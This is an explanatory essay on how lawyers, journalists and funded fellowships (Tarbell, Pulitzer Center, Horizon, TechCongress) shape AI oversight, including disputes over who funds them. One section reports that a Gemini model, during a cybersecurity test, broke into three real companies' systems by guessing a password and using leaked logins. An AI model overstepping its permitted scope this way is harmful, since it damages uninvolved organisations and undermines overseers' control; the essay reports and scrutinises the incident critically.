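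An expert can calculate that a model took 9 × 10^24 operations to train, but can't do legal work such as representing the developer in court, questioning the other side's engineer or advising on whether the AI Act applies. An engineer with a law degree and admission to practise can do that work, but the degree takes three years full-time in the United States, during which their knowledge of frontier models would become less current.

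An engineer who mainly wants courts and agencies to get technical facts right is usually better off working as an expert or adviser than getting a law degree. The degree makes sense for someone who wants to spend a career litigating or advising an agency on its powers. Lawyers need less extra training to work on AI. They can learn to read a test report and check a compute estimate without another degree, and they can hire an expert for anything harder.

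A large law firm can put a lawyer and several experts on the same case. A small agency such as DIGIT may not have that option, and its lawyer has to recognise a technical problem before asking anyone for help. If a developer told DIGIT that its new model fell below 10^26 operations, the agency's lawyer could help most by asking which parameters the developer had counted.

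## Journalists

Journalists can't force a company to hand over its logs, as lawyers can if a court agrees, so they depend on people who volunteer documents and on companies that choose to answer questions. But they don't need a statute or a lawsuit to publish what they find. In September 2026, a newspaper's questions led Google to confirm that one of its models had broken into three companies' systems. Google had decided not to announce the break-ins.

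A news story has no legal force, but it can change what a company does within days. Reporting one takes time and expertise that many newsrooms can't afford, and philanthropists worried about AI now pay for some of the reporters. Critics say this money biases the coverage.

### From a tip to a response

Suppose an engineer tells a reporter that his employer missed the invented rule's 15-day deadline after one of its agents entered another firm's computers. The reporter needs evidence beyond his word, such as a log, an internal message or a colleague who saw the same thing. If only a few people had access to the log, publishing it could identify him, so she may have to confirm the facts elsewhere and leave the log out of the story, even if it is her best evidence.

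She then has to interpret the log. As with the visa forms, she needs to know whether anybody told the agent to do it. In this case, the testers might have listed an outside address as a target by mistake. She would also want to know how many other runs there were. An outside researcher could help her, though many have ties to a developer.

She then asks the company for comment. Like a legislator at a hearing, she will learn more from a specific question. If she asks whether one of its models entered another firm's systems in May, the company has to confirm it, deny it or decline to answer. Many companies would rather confirm it and add their own explanation, because the story may appear anyway.

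After publication, the company can change its policy, a legislator can call a hearing, or a regulator can treat the story as a tip and demand records the reporter couldn't get. Often none of them does anything. It is easiest to credit a story with a change when the company reverses a practice soon after the story runs.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

On 17 May 2024, days after two senior researchers left OpenAI, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported on the agreement that the company asked departing employees to sign. It barred them from ever criticising OpenAI and even from admitting that the agreement existed, according to the passage quoted by Willison (2024). Anyone who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, a stake in the company that they had already earned, probably worth millions of dollars.

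OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied the next day that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the provision. He called it one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" running OpenAI, according to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. He also said the company had started revising its exit paperwork about a month earlier.

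Vox then obtained more documents, which showed that Altman and other senior executives had signed papers that put former employees' equity at risk, according to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*. One letter gave departing staff 60 days to sign a release if they wanted to keep their equity. Soon afterwards OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity. It also said it would release them from their promises not to criticise the company and remove such promises from its standard paperwork.

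To understand these documents, Piper needed to know what vested equity was and whose signature mattered, not how a language model works. Her knowledge of AI may have helped her get the documents, because a researcher risking a fortune would probably rather talk to someone who understands why people are leaving. This is a guess, since Vox protected its sources.

Piper's Vox stories deserve much of the credit for OpenAI's reversal. If Altman was right that the company was already revising its exit agreement, future employees might have received a milder one anyway. But he offered to help people who had already signed only after the first story, and OpenAI's general release of former employees came after the second. The stories' effect on the law is harder to establish. SB 53 later protected some employees who report dangers at AI developers, but many people had asked for that protection, and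 there is no good evidence that the stories persuaded California's legislators.

### A Gemini model in three companies' systems

The Wall Street Journal reported on 18 September 2026 that a Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, during a test run by Irregular, an Israeli firm that assesses models for several developers. Irregular had told the model to get information from an invented company, but a real company had the same name and the test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet, according to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*. In one run, the model guessed passwords until it got into a protected system. In two others, it searched the web, found login details that companies had exposed in public repositories, and used them.

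Irregular informed Google in late July. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* explains that Google decided not to tell the public because the hacks had done no harm. Google also didn't regard them as misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, because the model stopped once it identified the companies as real. Google confirmed the incidents only after the Journal asked about them. It said it had notified the three companies and federal authorities, but didn't name the companies or say which version of Gemini was involved.

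It is unclear how the Journal found out. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had already disclosed incidents linked to Irregular, according to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026), so a reporter who followed the subject closely and knew the firm's other customers could have found out by asking each of them whether it had had a similar incident.

Technical knowledge was also useful for describing what happened. Engadget wrote that the model escaped by finding a loophole in its test environment, while Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, thought the details suggested human error. The cause matters because developers need stronger barriers if the model defeated one, whereas a checklist might have prevented the episode if somebody left a connection open. The published facts fit an open connection better,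 though the model still guessed a real company's password.

Journalists can also introduce mistakes when they rewrite another newsroom's scoop. A Hindustan Times headline, *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*, described the victims as AI companies, although Google hadn't identified them.

Google's most reassuring claim, that the model stopped when it recognised a real company, is the hardest to check. A reporter would need the logs to find out how many commands the model ran between getting in and stopping, and whether it mentioned a real company in its reasoning trace before it used the stolen login.

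The Journal can take credit for the disclosure, because Google had chosen to stay silent. SB 53 probably wouldn't have led to disclosure, since nobody seems to have been hurt. But the story didn't get the test fixed, as Irregular said it had resolved all known problems weeks earlier. The story also didn't prompt Dario Amodei's essay calling for an industry-wide slowdown, which Hindustan Times linked to the breaches, including Google's. He published it on 12 September, six days before the Journal's report. The European Commission was already questioning developers by then, and it is unclear whether regulators learned anything from the story that Google hadn't already told them.

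### How many reporters cover AI

No public count of full-time AI reporters seems to exist, so any total is a guess. If 30 to 50 English-language outlets each have two to five, there would be 60 to 250, far fewer than the number of engineers the US government alone tried to hire through Tech Force. Many more reporters write about AI as part of a business, politics or technology beat.

Newsrooms also advertise jobs with "AI" in the title that have little to do with reporting on AI, so applicants have to read the duties, as with federal technology jobs. The San Francisco Standard won a $150,000 grant to build products such as an AI-powered app and a searchable archive, according to Gazetteer SF's *San Francisco Standard is going ‘AI-native’*. The same article describes an "AI rewrite specialist" at the Plain Dealer in Ohio, who helps turn reporters' notes into drafts.

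Some openings go to reporters who are already known for covering the subject. On one day in October 2026, the trade site Talking Biz News ran headlines about Euronews hiring a technology reporter and another technology reporter leaving the New York Times for The Atlantic. An engineer with no published stories is unlikely to win that kind of job. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit founded in 2022, trains such people and pays them to work in a newsroom. If it supports 20 fellows at a time, they would hold between 8% and a third of the posts in the estimate above.

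Tarbell says the shortage exists because newsrooms lack money for long investigations and busy technology desks favour product launches and funding deals. Tarbell made this argument to donors, but the explanation is plausible. Outside funding for this kind of work predates Tarbell. Future Perfect, the Vox section where Piper worked, began in 2018 with support from the Rockefeller Foundation.

### The Tarbell fellowship

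The fellowship lasts a year and is open to journalists and experts in other subjects. Fellows first take a full-time remote course on AI and journalism, with graded assignments, and attend a week-long summit. They then work as newsroom reporters from September to May, and may be able to stay for another year. Tarbell Center's *Fellowship* describes the training as a three-month programme, though the 2027 course runs for nine weeks, from 7 June to 6 August, with the summit later in August.

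Applications for 2027–28 closed on 22 November 2026. Candidates who pass the first round do a work test and then interview with Tarbell and with newsrooms, so an editor has to want them too. Most need the right to work in the United States, the United Kingdom or Hong Kong, where the partner newsrooms are, because Tarbell rarely sponsors visas. Past host newsrooms include CBS News, Time and MIT Technology Review.

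Fellows in the next class will earn $75,000 to $120,000, depending on experience and cost of living. Senior fellows, who need at least seven years' professional experience, will earn $115,000 to $135,000. The previous round paid $60,000 to $80,000, or $90,000 to $110,000 for senior fellows (Roush, 2026, *Tarbell program for AI reporting seeks applicants*). Half of US reporters earned less than about $60,000 in 2024, so a fellow who wants to stay in journalism may have to take a pay cut when the fellowship ends.

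The programme grew from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025, and the Tarbell Center planned to take 20 in 2026. Tarbell reported on a fundraising page in September 2025 that 42% of alumni of its full-time fellowship had moved into journalism jobs at leading outlets. Others were freelancing, had left journalism, or had stayed at their host newsroom for another year at Tarbell's expense.

That percentage probably represents ten people at most, because Tarbell had made only 25 placements by then and some of those were still under way. It also doesn't show how many would have found such a job anyway. A better test would compare fellows with the finalists whom Tarbell narrowly rejected.

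There is some evidence that the training improves reporting. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, wrote in a comment on the fundraising page that several fellows had interviewed him. He said they had read the papers they asked about, made fewer factual errors than most journalists he dealt with, and pressed him on the limits of his work. He isn't a neutral judge, since he works in AI safety and was recommending a $10,000 donation at the time, but he is well placed to spot mistakes in coverage of his own research.

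### Ten million dollars for newsrooms

In October 2026 Tarbell promised to give newsrooms and new media ventures at least $10 million in grants by the end of 2027, 20 times the $500,000 it had planned to spend on a pilot in 2026. The first two grants went to projects connected with NPR, the US public radio network: $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, a video podcast by Kevin Roose and Casey Newton, and $250,000 for NPR's Power and Influence team.

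Future Tarbell Center grants should normally be between $50,000 and $500,000, but could reach several million dollars (Abu-Fadel 2026, *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*). Applications for the current round close on 11 December. The priorities include investigations of frontier companies, lobbying and campaign finance; incident reporting; AI in China; and the effect of AI on jobs (Roush 2026, *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism*).

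If a reporter costs $150,000 a year with benefits and overheads, the remaining $9.27 million could pay for about 60 people for a year. Some of it will go to editors, producers and travel, and newsrooms may use some to replace money they would have spent anyway. The money could still noticeably increase the number of people who cover AI full-time. The new jobs might not last, because a newsroom that creates a team with a two-year grant needs other funding in the third year.

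### The Pulitzer Center's fellowship

The Pulitzer Center, a US nonprofit that funds journalism, runs an AI Accountability Fellowship. In September 2026 it announced its fifth class, nine journalists from countries including Jordan, Malawi, Indonesia and Colombia. Each receives up to $25,000 over ten months, plus training and mentoring, and reports for an outlet in their own region. The fellowship suits a working journalist with an investigation in mind much better than an engineer who wants a first newsroom job.

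The fellows investigate data centres and other infrastructure, models that governments use to make decisions, and surveillance. The center's announcement, Pulitzer Center's *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows*, criticises technology companies for "pushing inevitability and extinction narratives" and stresses the harm that AI does now. Tarbell's fundraising page, by contrast, lists AI-enabled bioterrorism and loss of control among the risks that reporters should understand. But both organisations want investigations of powerful companies, and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism in London has hosted Tarbell fellows and employs one of this year's Pulitzer fellows.

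The Pulitzer Center also has funders with views on AI, such as the Ford Foundation, the Omidyar Network and Humanity AI, a pooled fund that supports workers' rights and democratic institutions as well as journalism. Starting this year, the center's fellows must write a plan for getting their findings to policymakers and affected communities. Some editors would consider this requirement too close to advocacy.

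The center says earlier fellows' work led to new legislation in Brazil and uncovered evidence used in lawsuits. It doesn't name the law or the cases in its announcement, so it is hard to judge how much the reporting contributed.

### OpenAI's complaint to NBC

In October 2025 a Tarbell fellow at NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofits that criticised it. One of the nonprofits in the story was the Future of Life Institute, which also funds Tarbell. OpenAI complained privately to NBC. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reports that the company objected to who had paid for the reporting, not to the reporting itself. NBC then quietly added a note to the story disclosing the connection.

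The Future of Life Institute has given Tarbell between $100,000 and $1 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. Tarbell's largest donor is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which manages much of the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The foundation has long supported work on AI risk and has ties to effective altruism. The critics see Tarbell as part of a wider effort by these donors to gain influence, and they make a similar complaint about fellows in congressional offices.

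Tarbell defends itself by pointing to its editorial firewall, which bars funders from influencing what journalists report. Its director, Cillian Crosson, told Tani that Tarbell never directs "coverage, assignments, or angles". He also said it was telling that OpenAI had attacked the reporters instead of answering their findings. He later told Semafor that there are two barriers, one between donors and Tarbell and the other between Tarbell and the newsrooms it pays. Tarbell names donors who give more than $10,000 and asks newsrooms to disclose its support.

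People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC News and Vox Media said fellows work under those newsrooms' own editors. An executive at one outlet that has worked with Tarbell thought OpenAI was "looking for a conspiracy, instead of inward". OpenAI declined to comment to Tani. Coefficient Giving said it has no involvement in coverage decisions.

The firewall addresses the critics' accusation that donors dictate stories, for which they haven't produced an example. It doesn't address their better argument, that Tarbell can affect what the public reads without editing any stories, because it chooses the fellows, the newsrooms and the priority subjects. As the Washington Examiner points out, NBC announced large layoffs in October 2025, a month after its fellow arrived. A newsroom that has a free AI reporter while it cuts other staff will probably publish more about AI than its editors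 would have paid for themselves.

The Tarbell Center says in its profile on the jobs site Idealist that it selects people on merit and understanding within its priority areas, not ideology. But its fundraising page lists journalists' scepticism about the risks of advanced AI among the reasons for poor coverage. Sceptics could still win a place, but fewer may apply to an organisation that sees their opinion as one cause of poor coverage.

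Tani, a media reporter at Semafor, advised editors to think twice before accepting journalists paid by a group with a point of view, though he praised the fellows' scoops. Semafor had briefly taken on a fellow and ended the arrangement without publishing any of the fellow's work.

US public television offers a stricter precedent. PBS tells producers to avoid even the public perception that a funder has influenced a programme, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. The New York station WNET returned a gift from the Arnold Foundation less than three months after launching a series on public pensions, a subject on which the foundation had campaigned. If newsrooms applied that standard to AI, they would lose some of the reporters who are hardest to replace. A more practical rule would bar fellows from covering their own funders. NBC could have given the story on OpenAI's legal threats to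 another reporter, or at least disclosed the connection from the start.

### Money from AI companies

OpenAI also funds newsrooms. In 2024 it and Microsoft each promised $2.5 million in cash and $2.5 million in credits for their own products to a programme run by the Lenfest Institute, a nonprofit that supports local journalism. Each of the first five newsrooms received $500,000 to hire an AI fellow for two years, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft fund $10M Lenfest Institute AI local news project*. In September 2026 OpenAI added another $5 million in cash and $5 million in credits (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships*).

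These fellows mostly build tools. At the start, the Seattle Times planned to use AI to analyse advertising, and the Philadelphia Inquirer planned to use it to search its archive. Because the fellows don't report on OpenAI, the company has less opportunity than Tarbell to shape coverage by choosing reporters. But a newsroom that relies on OpenAI's money and software may become reluctant to criticise it. Werdmuller (2026), who took part as a technology director at ProPublica, writes in *The Lenfest AI Collaborative has additional funding* that he never felt he had to abandon his cautious approach to AI. He is only one participant, and ProPublica has other sources of money.

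Some deals give companies something specific in return. Engadget's *Axios partners with OpenAI, forgetting the scorpion stung the frog* reports that OpenAI paid for Axios to open local newsletters in four more cities and got the right to use Axios content to answer people's questions. Vox Media, which owns Vox, announced a licensing deal with OpenAI less than two weeks after Piper's first story on the exit agreements. Readers have as much reason to want to know about these deals as about who funds a Tarbell fellow.

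### Testing the coverage for bias

The Washington Examiner's review of articles by the 2025 Tarbell fellows is the closest thing to a content analysis. It found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent subjects and that many of their angles were popular with effective altruists. But the review gives no counts and doesn't compare the fellows with anyone else. AI reporters with no connection to Tarbell might have covered the same subjects that year.

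The subjects the fellows cover are also weak evidence of a slant. They include deepfakes, cheating, bigotry in AI models and data centres' energy use, which worry many people who have no interest in effective altruism. The Pulitzer Center, which objects to talk of extinction, also funds reporting on data centres. Tani noted that some of the fellows' scoops were positive about AI, and that others criticised Anthropic as well as OpenAI. Since Coefficient Giving has ties to Anthropic, the criticism of Anthropic counts somewhat against the idea that fellows protect companies connected to their funders.

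A proper study would compare fellows' stories with those of other AI reporters at the same outlets in the same months. The people classifying the stories shouldn't know who wrote them. They could record the subject, whom the reporter quoted, whether the company covered had a chance to reply, and how many corrections followed. If fellows quoted researchers funded by Coefficient Giving much more often than their colleagues did, the critics would have a stronger case.

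That study would still miss any effect on the amount of coverage, because it would include only stories that somebody wrote. To measure the amount, researchers could follow newsrooms that wanted a Tarbell fellow and compare those that got one with those that didn't. There doesn't seem to be a published study of either kind. The new grants make the second kind easier, since Tarbell will soon have a list of newsrooms that applied and could tell researchers which ones it turned down.

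## How the AI safety field recruits for these jobs

The AI safety field (the researchers, nonprofits and funders concerned with severe harm from advanced AI) pays people to change careers through several programmes, including the Tarbell fellowship. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, runs the best-known programme in Washington. It places specialists in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks and covers their salaries.

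Horizon places nearly everyone it accepts in a job, and most of its alumni stay in policy. This is weaker evidence of impact than it may seem, because some fellows would have worked in Washington anyway, and nobody seems to have measured how many. Critics object that a foundation with ties to AI companies funds people who help write AI law.

### From career advice to a permanent post

Recruitment usually starts with career advice. 80,000 Hours, which came out of the effective altruism movement in Oxford in 2011, published a guide to AI policy careers in 2017. By 2024 it ranked AI governance and policy first among its recommended careers, above technical AI safety research. In 2025 it announced it would focus on risks from AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

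Someone persuaded by the advice can then take a course. BlueDot Impact, a London nonprofit, runs online courses in which small groups discuss set readings with a facilitator. These courses take a few hours a week, so an engineer can find out whether they like the subject before giving up a salary.

The next step is often a research fellowship. Fellows at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which began at the University of Oxford, spend about three months on a single question with a supervisor and finish with a piece of writing to show an employer. LawAI does much the same with lawyers. A funded placement such as Horizon's then gives them experience inside an institution, and some move from there to a permanent post. Many people skip steps, and Horizon doesn't require policy experience.

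It is harder to say what employers lack. In 80,000 Hours' 2018 and 2019 surveys, leaders of effective altruist organisations listed government and policy experts among the people their movement most needed. Interviews published in 2024 by MATS, a research training programme, covered only technical teams, which mostly wanted people who could run experiments well. Neither the surveys nor the interviews included Senate offices or regulators, which do much of the hiring for these jobs.

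The evidence from those employers is anecdotal. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* reports that congressional staff come to Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-centre think tank, because their boss "wants to do something on AI" and has told them nothing more. Hammond thinks technical people are especially scarce on the right. *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023) describes a similar problem about a decade earlier, when Travis Moore, then a Democratic staffer, had to work out his boss's position on a cybersecurity bill. Nobody in Congress could answer his questions, so he took them to a big technology company, which made him "deeply uncomfortable". Both men describe offices that need someone who can answer staffers' questions, not necessarily a researcher with a doctorate.

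Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has funded 80,000 Hours, BlueDot, the Centre for the Governance of AI and Horizon. A person can go from reading a first article about AI careers to working in a Senate office with support from the same funder at every stage. This makes the path easier to follow, but if the foundation changed its priorities, every stage could weaken at once.

### The Horizon fellowship

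Horizon's fellowship began inside Open Philanthropy, which in January 2022 recommended $2,869,940 for that year's cohort (Open Philanthropy, 2022). The programme sought people with an interest or expertise in the long-term effects of AI, biosecurity and related technologies, and Open Philanthropy expected most of them to be new to policy. A spokesperson for the foundation told Politico (*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, October 2023) that Horizon's founders ran the fellowship as consultants until they had their own legal entity and could pay fellows directly. One of the founders, Remco Zwetsloot, now leads Horizon with Joan Gass.

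Horizon says it takes no government or corporate money, according to fundsforNGOs. When Politico asked Zwetsloot how much of its funding still came from Open Philanthropy, he didn't answer. *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a page in Grantable's grants database, lists $11.8 million in 2023 from Good Ventures, a foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who are also Open Philanthropy's main donors. The next largest gift listed for that year was $125,000. These entries imply that Good Ventures gave 99% of the money, but the true share may be lower because databases like this can miss individual donors.

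Applicants answer written questions, do interviews, provide references, and complete a short paid work test. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), a repost of Horizon's latest call for applications, lists three levels for the 2027 cohort.

| Level | Typical experience | First term | Annual salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior fellow | Under 3 years, no PhD | 6 months, think tanks only | $78,000 |
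| Fellow | 3 years or more, or a PhD | 12 months | $130,000 |
| Senior fellow | 12 years or more, with leadership | 12 months | $190,000 or more |

Fellows can renew for a second term. They also get $17,000 in place of benefits, $3,000 for professional development and up to $3,000 to move to Washington, so a mid-level fellow could receive $153,000 in the first year. Many House legislative staff earn far less, so a fellow who wants to stay in the same office may have to accept a pay cut, as a Tarbell fellow may in a newsroom.

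Training is remote and part-time and lasts ten weeks, according to the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Fellows study how the federal government works and practise writing memos and analysing policy. The course ends with a weekend in Washington, where they meet people who work on emerging technology.

Matching comes next, in April and May. Fellows choose which offices to approach, and Horizon introduces them, comments on their applications and prepares them for interviews. Most get more than one offer. Once they start, the host directs their work and Horizon pays them. The host gets a full-time specialist without paying a salary, which largely explains why nearly every fellow finds a place.

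Horizon's cohorts are small. The 2025 cohort, its largest up to then, had 27 fellows, according to Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. By the summer of 2026, Horizon counted more than 100 fellows and alumni in total. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that most of the fellows in place in late 2023 had backgrounds in AI or biotechnology, and that one specialised in space.

Over 90% of Horizon alumni have moved into full-time policy or government roles, according to the 2026 call. Earlier, when Horizon had placed just over 50 people, Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, wrote in *Horizon Institute for Public Service* that everyone who had finished the fellowship had stayed in policy or public service.

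"Policy" seems to include think tanks here, and Open Philanthropy has given large grants to several think tanks that host fellows. A fellow who moves from a Horizon salary to a think tank post funded by the same foundation would then count towards the 90% just as much as one who becomes a civil servant. Horizon could make the figure more informative by publishing how many alumni work for employers that its funders don't support.

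### The Career Accelerator

In 2025 Horizon started the Career Accelerator, a lighter programme for people who need help finding a first job in AI policy. It is remote and part-time, and it offers mentors, comments on applications, introductions to hiring managers and money. It was open to everyone from current students to mid-career professionals. Applications for the first cohort closed on 6 May 2025, according to Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Horizon Career Accelerator 2025*.

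The second cohort had 45 participants. In a job advertisement for a director, the Horizon Institute for Public Service said it wanted to reach 100 to 150 people a year and give them more than $1 million in total. The maximum grant in the first year was $50,000, and Horizon would not fund tuition, lobbying or campaign work. By 2026 the maximum was $100,000, according to La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026).

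Few participants can get close to that much. A budget of $1 million would pay for only ten grants of $100,000, or an average of $7,000 to $10,000 each if it were divided among all participants. Most people will benefit mainly from the programme's advice and introductions. These cost little to provide, but their effect is even harder to measure than that of a salary, because someone who found a job after three calls with a mentor might have found it anyway.

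### TechCongress, the AAAS and Brussels

Moore founded TechCongress because he was uncomfortable having to consult a technology company. It places technologists in congressional offices for about a year, and he modelled it on a programme that brings health professionals to Congress. TechCongress had placed 140 people by February 2026, according to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026).

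TechCongress recruits generalists. Moore told Bordelon that it is a "red flag" if an applicant wants to work only on AI or only on cryptocurrency. One early fellow, Victoria Houed, had hoped to work on consumer protection but went to the office of the Speaker of the House, where she worked on a broadband bill and helped write an antitrust report on digital markets. She later shaped AI policy at the Commerce Department, where that experience was evidently useful. Someone determined to work on frontier models might still dislike not knowing which issues they would work on.

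The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) runs a much older and larger programme, which has sent scientists and engineers into government for about 50 years. It placed more than 270 in 2023, most of whom had nothing to do with AI. The federal government, science foundations and nonprofits supply most of the money.

In Europe the nearest equivalent to Horizon is probably the Talos Fellowship. The nonprofit Training for Good, which also started the Tarbell fellowship, launched it in 2022 as the EU Tech Policy Fellowship. Fellows study EU technology policy remotely, meet officials in Brussels, and can then take a paid placement of several months, usually at a think tank. The European Commission borrows staff whose employers keep paying them, but mainly from national governments, so a European donor can't easily pay for a specialist to spend a year in the AI Office, as an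 American donor can in a Senate office. Britain is closer to the American model because, according to Transformer, its technology department has fellowships that encourage people in industry to spend a year on secondment in the public sector.

| Programme | Usual host | Main funding | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Congress, agencies and think tanks | Open Philanthropy and related donors, at least in its early years | More than 100 fellows and alumni |
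| TechCongress | Congress | Foundations such as Knight and Ford | 140 placed by February 2026 |
| AAAS | Agencies and Congress | Government, foundations and nonprofits | More than 270 in 2023 |
| Talos | Think tanks | Philanthropy | Small cohorts |

The programmes are financially connected. TechCongress started with money from LinkedIn's co-founder Reid Hoffman and now refuses corporate donations. Impala's *HORIZON INSTITUTE FOR PUBLIC SERVICE*, another database page, lists a grant to it of about $240,000 from Horizon. Horizon also gave about $150,000 to the AAAS and $544,000 to the Federation of American Scientists. When Politico asked about Horizon's influence, both Horizon and Open Philanthropy pointed to TechCongress and the AAAS as other groups that pay for congressional fellows. Both groups do, but by the end of 2023 Horizon was helping to fund at least one of them.

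TechCongress's retention rate depends on which jobs are counted. Moore said in 2023 that just under a third of fellows were able to stay in Congress, though two-thirds wanted to. In 2026 he said two-thirds of graduates had moved into public service or nonprofit organisations. A programme could report either outcome as its success rate, but neither is directly comparable with Horizon's 90%, which also counts policy jobs outside government.

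### What a placement rate leaves out

A programme's placement rate can overstate how many people it adds to policy. Suppose a programme places all 100 of its fellows, a rate of 100%, but 60 of them would have entered policy anyway. It has added at most 40 people. If 15 of those 40 took posts that equally able candidates would have filled, and those candidates gave up on policy, the net gain is 25.

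The cost per additional person varies widely. At Horizon's middle salary, with benefits and development stipends, 100 fellows cost $15 million a year, excluding training and staff. This works out to $150,000 for each person placed, $375,000 for each of the 40 and $600,000 for each of the 25. Even $600,000 could be worth paying if the extra people prevented a serious mistake in a law, but donors should know which of these costs they are paying.

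This calculation can also understate a programme's value. A Senate office with no money for a technologist gains one when a fellow arrives, even if that fellow would otherwise have joined a think tank. A fellow may start two years earlier than they would have alone, or reach a more powerful office, as Houed did. But a full estimate would have to subtract the work lost when somebody leaves a company's safety team for Washington.

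Each organisation on the recruitment path can also count the same person as a success. An engineer who read 80,000 Hours, took a BlueDot course, spent three months at the Centre for the Governance of AI and then joined Horizon might appear as a career change in all four organisations' annual reports. Adding up their totals would then overstate how many people the field has gained.

Targets can make this worse. In a job advertisement, the Horizon Institute for Public Service said the core goal of its fellowship and Accelerator was to "maximize the number of career transitions into technology policy work". The easiest way to raise that number is to accept people who are about to make the change anyway. Horizon may well avoid doing this, but a selection team can't tell from the number alone.

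Nobody seems to have evaluated Horizon, TechCongress or the AAAS fellowship against a comparison group. Founders Pledge interviewed Horizon fellows and people who work in US policy. All the fellows it interviewed said Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service, and all planned to continue. That is some evidence of an effect, but people tend to speak well of a programme that found them a job, and Founders Pledge thought it was too early to judge the effect on careers.

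A temporary placement can affect someone's later career. Teach For America places graduates in schools in poor areas for two years. In *The Impact of Voluntary Youth Service on Future Outcomes* (2015), Will Dobbie and Roland Fryer found that taking part made people more likely to work in education later. They compared applicants whose selection scores fell just above the cutoff with those just below it. The two groups should have been much alike, except that more of the first group joined. A year in the Senate could have a similar effect on an engineer, but the jobs are too different to assume the effect would be the same size.

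Horizon could try the same method, although its cohorts are small. If 24 of 27 fellows worked in policy three years later, compared with 16 of 27 finalists it had narrowly rejected, the gap would be 30 percentage points. Allowing only for chance, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to 52 points. Four cohorts with the same results would narrow that range to roughly 19 to 41. Horizon has now recruited enough people to attempt this, provided it kept its scores and can persuade rejected applicants to answer a survey.

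### Who may pay a government fellow

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities, state and local governments and eligible nonprofits. An assignment can last up to two years and be extended by up to two more. The agency and the lending organisation agree on who pays the salary. During the assignment, the conflict-of-interest law for federal employees applies to the borrowed person and also covers the lending organisation's finances.

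Politico reported that this Act also lets nonprofits pay fellows on Capitol Hill, and the Washington Examiner repeated the claim in *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. But the Act's definition of a federal agency covers executive departments and some bodies that serve Congress, such as the Library of Congress. It does not list the offices of members or committees, which take fellows under their own chamber's rules.

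In the Senate, a fellow who works full-time for an office for more than 90 days in a year must agree in writing to follow the Senate's code of conduct, and the fellow's supervisor must report who pays the fellow. Under House ethics guidance, offices should not give fellows duties that directly or indirectly benefit the sponsoring organisation, except by broadening the fellows' knowledge.

Both sets of rules mainly concern the organisation that sponsors the fellow. Horizon sells nothing and gains no money if Congress passes an AI bill. The critics are concerned about Horizon's donor and the companies that donor has ties to, which the rules cover much less clearly. A Senate report could accurately name Horizon as the source of a fellow's salary and still leave readers unaware of Open Philanthropy.

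### The dispute over Open Philanthropy's fellows

Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was paying, through Horizon, for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading AI legislation with Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license advanced AI developers, had a Horizon fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

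Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called this a conflict of interest and argued that fellows should not draft legislation or educate lawmakers on subjects where their backers might gain. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. A senior officer of the foundation sat on Anthropic's board, and the foundation's former chief executive was married to Anthropic's president.

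Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, also worried that attention to extinction would distract Congress from the bias, misinformation and loss of privacy that AI was already causing. She thought licensing would protect the largest companies because few others could meet the requirements.

Zwetsloot replied that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals". He said Horizon didn't screen applicants for a belief in long-term AI risk or direct fellows to particular congressional offices. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, denied that money motivated the foundation or its grantees, and argued that rules for frontier models would burden the richest companies most. Moskovitz pledged to put any returns from his Anthropic investment into philanthropy.

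Some of the accusations are weak. Fortune (2023) described the influence as covert, but Open Philanthropy had published the grant, and Politico found many of the placements on Horizon's website. The two linked companies also disagreed about licensing. OpenAI's chief executive had urged Congress to adopt it, while an Anthropic co-founder opposed it because it looked like "picking winners". The article also didn't show that a fellow had written a clause to help either company. Young's office said its fellow had little to do with AI policy, and an aide to the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow had worked mostly on a law about semiconductors and science. Blumenthal's office wouldn't say whether its fellow was working on licensing.

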